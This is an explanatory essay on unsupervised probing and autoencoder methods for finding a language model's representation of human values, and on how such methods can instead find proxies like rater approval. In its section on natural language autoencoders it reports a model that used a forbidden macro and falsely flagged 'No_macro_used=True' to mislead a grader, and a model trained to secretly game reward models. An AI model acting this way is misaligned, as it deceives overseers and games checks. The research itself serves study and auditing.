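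They could also measure the direction on stories, without training anything. In one story, a gentle nurse sedates the residents, sincerely believing they need rest. In another, a spiteful manager cancels the sedatives to annoy the night staff, so the residents are awake when their families arrive. A direction for human values should score the manager's story higher, while a direction for good character should score the nurse's higher.

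The final experiment would test whether misalignment changes a model's representation of what people value or only the model's own preferences. Researchers could ask a model, before and after training on insecure code, to predict which evenings various residents would be glad of. Because a misaligned model's answers might be deceptive, they could also train a probe on the original model to read what each resident wants, then check whether it still works on the misaligned one. If it does, the training changed the model's preferences but not its representation of what the residents want, and the direction that moved is separate from the one that represents what people value.

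## Finding concepts without labels

Nearly all the probes described so far depended on labels, and a label can record the proxy instead of the value. Some researchers therefore try to find concepts from the activations alone. The best-known attempt was a search for truth, but its difficulties also apply to human values.

### A probe that has to agree with itself

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) replaces labels with the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. The researchers turn each yes-or-no question into a contrast pair, two texts that differ only in the answer. For the care home, one text might be "Do the residents want the sedative? Yes" and the other the same question followed by "No". The researchers run the model on both texts and save its activation at the end of each.

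The most obvious difference between the two activations is the last word. To stop a probe from simply reading that word, the researchers subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and the average "No" activation from every "No" activation. A linear probe then gives each text a probability of being true, *p⁺* for the "Yes" version and *p⁻* for the "No" version. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) trains the probe to minimise the average of this loss over all pairs:

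*[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²*

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe that always output 0.5 would satisfy it, so the second term penalises indecision and is zero only if one of the probabilities is zero. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. The probe's final output is the average of *p⁺* and *1 − p⁻*. The loss does not determine which end of the direction means "true", so the researchers scored each probe both ways round and kept the better result.

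Averaged over ten datasets and five models, CCS was 71.2% accurate, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained on labels. The researchers also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with wrongly answered questions. This lowered one model's own accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9% but did not lower the accuracy of CCS on that model. CCS had apparently found something other than the answer the model was about to give.

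### Any yes-or-no feature will do

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that every yes-or-no feature of the questions can be consistent in this way, although Burns and colleagues had expected few features other than truth to be. A probe with *p⁺ = h* and *p⁻ = 1 − h* is consistent for any feature *h* that is 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest, such as whether the question contains an even number of letters.

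- The first term of the loss is *[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = (h − h)² = 0*.
- The second term is *min(h, 1 − h)²*. Since *h* is either 0 or 1, one of these two numbers is 0, so this term is 0 as well.

The loss can't go below zero, so this probe is optimal, and its final output is *½[h + (1 − (1 − h))] = h*. A second theorem covers probes that are not perfectly confident. With a slightly corrected loss, anyone can convert such a probe into one that reports a different feature and has the same loss.

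The theorems prove that these probes exist, but not that they can be linear or that training will find them. A linear probe can give opposite answers to the two texts in a pair only if the activations encode whether the last word *matches* the feature. A model might not compute that for an irrelevant feature, so it took experiments to learn whether trained linear probes behave this way.

In the first experiment, the researchers gave Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, prompts that each contained a film review and ended by calling it "positive" or "negative". They added "Banana" to a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the other half. They tested CCS and two simpler methods that ignore consistency: principal component analysis (PCA) on the difference between the two activations, and k-means, which sorts those differences into two clusters. On ordinary prompts, all three methods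 recovered the reviews' sentiment well. With the added words, their accuracy on sentiment fell to chance, 50%. PCA, k-means and many of the CCS probes instead detected which word had been added, some of the CCS probes perfectly.

The second experiment used a more natural distraction. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert on film reviews and included either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", chosen at random. All three methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately but failed to predict the sentiment of the review. A probe trained on labels still predicted the sentiment well, so the activations contained that information. A model trained to follow instructions was more resistant to the distraction, but repeating Alice's opinion several times produced a similar result in that model too.

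Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may detect only whether the two uses of "positive" or "negative" in the prompt match, rather than Alice's opinion. A third experiment makes this less likely to be the whole explanation. Alice sorted texts by topic, and the prompt explained that she disliked capitalism and always gave the wrong answer when the topic was a company. She had not yet given an opinion on the final text, so there was nothing to match. Nearly half of the CCS probes still predicted her wrong answer on texts about companies, while PCA and k-means mostly predicted the right one.

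### Opinions about what is good

Text about values includes many people who, like Alice, have opinions about what is good, such as inspectors, brochure writers, relatives and narrators. Each person's opinions are usually consistent. For example, an inspector who approves of the sedation will reject the claim that it is bad. By the first theorem, a probe for the inspector's opinion and a probe for what the residents value can both have zero loss.

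Which concept an unlabelled method finds depends on how strongly the model represents each. In the earlier two-concept example, *v* and *r* recorded whether people value an outcome and whether a rater would approve of it. Suppose the difference between the two activations in a contrast pair is *v·u + 2r·w*, so that approval is again the stronger signal. When *v* and *r* agree in 95% of cases, PCA finds the direction *u + 2.13w*. Its score is *v + 4.27r*, which always has the same sign as *r*.

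Balanced examples make this worse. With equal numbers of all four combinations of *v* and *r*, a labelled difference of means gives exactly *u*, but PCA gives exactly *w*, because the activations vary most in that direction. Balanced examples help a labelled method because the labels indicate which of the two concepts the researcher wants. An unlabelled method doesn't have this information, so it returns the stronger concept.

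One reply, which Farquhar and colleagues attribute to Burns, is that a model will contain only a few truth-like features, so researchers could list them all and pick the right one. Farquhar and colleagues expect there to be many, because a model that predicts internet text benefits from representing the beliefs of political groups, cultures and famous people. It would also benefit from representing their opinions about what is good. But researchers may need only a few crossed cases to narrow down a long list. If each case eliminated half of the remaining candidates, ten would be enough to choose among 1,000. The hard part is still getting those ten labels from a rater without the same blind spot.

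Researchers could also look for a property that human values have and the proxies lack. Showing an inspector the medication records should change the inspector's opinion but not what a resident values. A method could penalise any probe whose reading changes between versions of a story where the inspector does and doesn't see the records, without labels for either version. This would exclude the uninformed inspector's opinion, but not what the residents wrote on the form or the opinion of a nurse who knew about the sedatives all along. Farquhar and colleagues predict this sort of failure when the concept is truth, because a feature for somebody else's beliefs will tend to satisfy the same consistency rules as the model's own knowledge.

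### Whether later methods answer the objection

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tried to repair CCS by sorting the contrast pairs into clusters and normalising each cluster separately, which should remove a distraction such as "Banana". A more ambitious method is Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), from Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*. ICM searches for a whole set of labels with a high score:

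*U = α · Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labels) − number of contradictions*

Here *xᵢ* is an example, *yᵢ* is its proposed label, *P* is the probability the model gives that label based on the others, and *α* is a weight. The first part is high when the labels follow a pattern the model can use to predict them. The second part prevents contradictions, such as labelling A better than B and B better than A. The search starts with a few random labels, then adds and revises labels, usually keeping changes that raise *U*.

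The table compares the accuracy of Llama models trained on ICM's labels with that of CCS and of the same models trained on supplied labels.

| Task | CCS | ICM | Supplied labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to maths problems | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| Judging answers about common misconceptions | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% |

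Wen and colleagues present the first part of the score as their answer to Farquhar and colleagues. The second row gives them some support, because a method that had found popular opinion should have done badly on questions where many people hold false beliefs. The third row is less informative about values. The correct answer in that test was the majority vote of four raters, so a high score could mean that ICM had found either helpfulness or approval. Wen and colleagues also used ICM to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet, which matched one trained with human labels. They judged the two assistants with another reward model, so the same question remains open.

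ICM's score doesn't rule out labels that follow Alice's stated opinions instead of the sentiment of the reviews. Suppose a model could predict each label with probability 0.99 if the labels followed her opinions, and 0.9 if they followed the sentiment. Over 1,000 reviews, the log-probabilities would add up to about −10 for her opinions and −105 for the sentiment. Neither set of labels would contain a contradiction, so ICM would choose the one that follows her opinions.

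Tests of other methods suggest this is a real risk. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested CCS, PCA and a variant of ICM that needs less compute, along with probes trained on easy labelled questions and applied to harder ones. When a character in the prompt agreed with a randomly chosen solution to a maths problem, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. For most methods, extra punctuation lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. The researchers also tested the methods on political statements whose accuracy was unrelated to whether they leaned left or right. Even with a question about accuracy in the prompt, almost every method sorted the statements by political leaning. Writing "what the residents value" in a prompt may therefore not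 be enough to direct an unlabelled method to that concept.

The final test mixed maths solutions with political value statements that a typical liberal or conservative might make. A good truth probe should be confident about the maths and give the political statements middling scores, but every method without full labels was about as confident about the politics as about the maths. The mixture was artificial, and some methods may have been telling the two datasets apart. Still, a confident score from a truth probe is poor evidence that a moral statement is right or that people would endorse it on reflection.

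Combining several unlabelled probes, or adding some labels from an easier task, helped in some tests but not reliably. Wen and colleagues report a different limitation. They invented a preference for poems that mention the sun, and ICM did no better than chance at finding it. The model already had a concept of a good poem, but no way to learn the invented preference. One resident's unusual wishes could be just as hard to find.

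Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026) used a variant of CCS that comes closer to values. In *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, they paired harmful statements with safe ones, such as "Women are too emotional to lead" and "Women are effective leaders in many fields". They tested 16 models to see whether agreeing with one statement went together with rejecting the other. In a control, they replaced "not" with the meaningless "ttt". This lowered the scores of models that had separated the two kinds of statement well, which suggests that those models were using the negation. But a model would also count as consistent if it consistently favoured the harmful statements, or if it represented only which statements are acceptable to say in public. The method measures how firmly a model holds some standard, but a researcher still has to find out which one.

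### What sparse autoencoders leave out

Sparse autoencoders look for many concepts at once, so the right one does not have to be the strongest. A common training loss is

*‖h − Σ aᵢfᵢ‖² + λ · Σ |aᵢ|*

where the first part measures how badly the features *fᵢ* rebuild the activation *h*, and the second penalises using many of them. Nothing in the loss rewards features that people can understand, as Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out. A person or a language model has to name them afterwards. The labelling prompt in *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) asks a model for the most specific thread that a feature's most strongly activating texts have in common, and tells it to answer "Unlabelable" if there isn't one. Researchers can then test a name by using it to predict where else the feature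 will be active.

This procedure is poor at detecting near-miss proxies. Suppose a feature represents rater approval, and the labeller reads the 20 texts on which it is most active. If people also value 95% of the outcomes that raters approve of, there is a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) that all 20 texts describe something people value. The labeller would then have no evidence against the name "what people value", and that name would also predict the feature's activity well on new texts. According to Šekrst and Geld, the OpenAI researchers who first automated the procedure warned that the procedure's test cannot distinguish what a feature does from something correlated with it.

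Features can also divide a concept badly, for example through *splitting*, where a larger dictionary replaces a general feature with several narrow ones. Instead of a feature for "somebody values this", the dictionary might contain separate features for valuing visits, food and sleep. Removing one of them would hardly change the model's advice, so a researcher could wrongly conclude that the model does not use the concept.

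The penalty causes a second fault, *absorption*. Suppose the activation for a family visit is the sum of two perpendicular directions of length one, "somebody values this" and "family visit". With a separate feature for each direction, the penalty is 2λ. A single feature that combines them rebuilds the activation just as well with a penalty of 1.41λ. The dictionary may therefore learn a visit feature that includes the valuing, while the general "somebody values this" feature doesn't activate on visits. The general feature's name would look right on every text that activated it, but the feature would miss the care-home case.

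The third fault is that SAEs discard information, as the earlier test on GPT-4 showed, and the discarded information may be what separates two close concepts. In the two-concept example without noise, one feature along *u + 2.13w* captures 97% of the variation in the activations. The part it misses is nearly zero in ordinary cases and large in crossed ones, so an SAE trained on ordinary text gains little by using a second feature to capture it.

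Some newer designs reduce these faults. Matryoshka SAEs must also rebuild the activation using only the first part of their dictionary, which encourages them to keep general features. *CBM-Bench* (2026) tested concept discovery in image models and found that Matryoshka SAEs produced more coherent concepts on average than the other SAEs. But coherence was low for every method, especially for concepts that occupy a small part of an image. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describe SAEs trained on activations averaged over a whole turn of conversation, which may suit concepts that take several sentences to express.

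When researchers already know which concept they want and have labels for it, a probe has an advantage over a sparse autoencoder (SAE) because it can use the whole activation, not only the part that the SAE's dictionary captures. In the reward models that Liu and colleagues edited, features trained on labels matched their intended attributes about twice as well as ordinary SAE features did. SAEs are more useful for finding candidates, which researchers can then test with crossed examples.

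### Turning activations into sentences

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduces a newer method, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which replaces the dictionary with English text. An NLA consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives one activation and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from those paragraphs alone. Training rewards the verbaliser when the rebuilt activation is close to the original.

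That reward doesn't require readable English, so before the main training the researchers taught both copies using summaries of the preceding text, written by another model. They also penalised the verbaliser for drifting from the style of those summaries. The finished NLAs recovered 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations of three Claude models.

#### Descriptions that mention a grader

NLA descriptions sometimes mention what a grader would like. During tests of Claude Mythos Preview, the model used a macro it had been told to avoid and added the line "No_macro_used=True" to its script. The descriptions mentioned misleading a grader, though the model's own output never did.

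In a simpler experiment, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number, while the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model nearly always gave an even number, and the descriptions of its activations included the reward for even numbers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in a description, rebuilt an activation from each version, and steered the model along the difference between the two. The model then gave odd numbers more often than when it was steered along a random direction.

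This is good evidence that the description had identified something that affects the choice. Šekrst and Geld offer a weaker reading, in which the steering direction only carries the content of the edit, and the model responds as if a prompt had said that even numbers were penalised. The experiment also tested only one of the four combinations of what the user wants (odd or even numbers) and what the formula rewards (odd or even numbers). A fuller version would test all four, and the descriptions would have to reflect both the user's preference and the formula's reward.

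NLAs also did better than SAEs in an auditing test. An AI agent had to find out why a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 behaved strangely, for example by adding chocolate to recipes. Its trainers had taught it that reward models have a list of odd preferences and that it should secretly satisfy them. Agents with an NLA could identify this cause without seeing the training data. SAEs did not reliably help. They had features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate, but none for exploiting a reward model. The result depended on the layer, however, since NLAs trained on a later one mentioned the habits but not the reward model.

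#### Why a wrong description can score well

The two-concept example shows that the training reward has little to do with naming the concept correctly. The reconstructor can recover all but about 4% of the variation from a description that mentions only whether a rater would approve, and all but about 15% from one that mentions only whether people value the outcome. Training therefore favours mentioning approval. Mentioning both would recover the last 4%, but that is a small gain for a system that already loses 20% to 40%.

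The wording can also be wrong without making the reconstruction worse. Suppose the verbaliser wrote "people want this" whenever a rater would approve. Because the two copies train together, the reconstructor could learn that "people want this" means a high value of *r*, and it would rebuild the activation just as well. The early training on summaries makes this drift less likely but would not reveal it. Šekrst and Geld argue more generally that a description can identify an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does.

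Experiments support this concern. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that NLAs produced false claims about the text at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat during training. Deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims. Claims were more reliable when they described broad themes rather than details, or when they recurred at several points in a text. Neither pattern helps much here, because "the residents would like this" and "the inspectors would like this" share a theme, and a mistaken name could recur every time.

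*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tested NLAs for Qwen3-8B on questions with known answers. Qwen usually identified a writer's native language or a book's historical period more accurately from NLA descriptions than from the text itself, so the descriptions contained information that the model could not easily report. But longer training made the descriptions less useful for some tasks, including identifying the historical period, even as the reconstructions kept improving.

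In their hardest test, a judge tried to work out the cause of a model's mistake from the NLA description alone. Qwen answered 30 multiple-choice questions in which a black square marked the right option, then one in which it marked a wrong option. When Qwen chose that wrong option, the researchers reran the question without the square to see whether the square had caused the mistake. The judge's scores stopped improving early in training, and none of the researchers' changes to the method helped. The activation may not contain the answer. Telling whether a model recommends sedation for the residents' sake or the inspectors' would require a similar judgement about causes.

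They also rewarded true claims and penalized false ones, which made claims about the text more accurate. A judge can check whether the brochure praises quiet evenings, but it can't check in the same way whether the model represents the residents as wanting them.

#### Checks that could separate the two

Researchers could run an NLA on stories in which the residents' wishes and the inspectors' approval vary independently, then ask a judge to guess both from the NLA's descriptions alone. The stories should imply the residents' wishes without stating them, because NLAs sometimes quote the text. If the judge guessed both correctly, the descriptions would contain the distinction. Researchers could then change "the inspectors would like this" to "the residents would like this" in a description and steer the model along the difference between the activations reconstructed from the two versions.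 As with a probe direction, they would separately measure the effects on the residents' predicted feelings and the predicted inspection score.

Describing the difference between two activations may be more sensitive than describing each one whole. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applies NLAs to such differences and reports some success with word analogies. If two stories differ only in what the residents want, subtracting one story's activations from the other's would remove most of what the stories share, including the approval that otherwise dominates the reconstruction.

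Another option is to question an activation oracle, which *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) defines as a fine-tuned copy of a model that answers questions about activations placed in its prompt. A researcher could ask it, "Do the residents want this?" But the question suggests an answer, and the oracle could reply from general knowledge about care homes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question shifted their oracles' scores by up to 10%, and that the oracles sometimes invented confident explanations. An NLA describes activations without being given a question, so a mention of the residents' wishes in its description is better evidence than an oracle's answer.

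### Concepts without a name

All of these methods end by describing concepts in human words, but a model may use a concept that people have no word for. For example, it might group together things people would be glad of a year later, or things a polite reviewer would not challenge. A labeller would probably call either group "good" or "valued", because those are the closest words.

*Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a post about work by John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos, Oyvind Tafjord and Been Kim, describes a way to name such a concept. The researchers leave the model unchanged and train only the vector for one new word, using examples of the concept. They can then use the word in prompts and ask the model what it means.

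In an early experiment, researchers trained a new word on very short, one-sentence answers and asked Gemma-3-4B for synonyms. One of its suggestions was "lack", which looked like a mistake. But when they asked for "a lack answer" to a request for a tiramisu recipe, the model replied: "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." Gemini-2.5-Pro also gave an unusually short recipe when asked for a "lack" answer. Asking for a single-sentence answer did not produce the same terse style. The post calls such words "machine-only synonyms".

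The example shows why searching a model using the word "values" can mislead. A model can use an ordinary English word in a way no person would guess, and a description that sounds wrong to people can be more accurate than one that sounds right. The researchers therefore test a proposed synonym or explanation by putting it into a prompt in place of the new word and checking whether the model behaves the same way.

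Researchers could apply this to the care home by training one new word on evenings that well-informed residents were glad of, and another on evenings that inspectors scored highly. They could ask the model to explain how the two words differ, then check whether its explanation of each word leads to the same advice as the word itself. People would still have to supply the examples, so any mistakes about what the residents were glad of would become part of the first word's meaning. The choice of test prompts matters just as much, because on ordinary evenings both words, and even a wrong explanation of either, should lead to the same advice.
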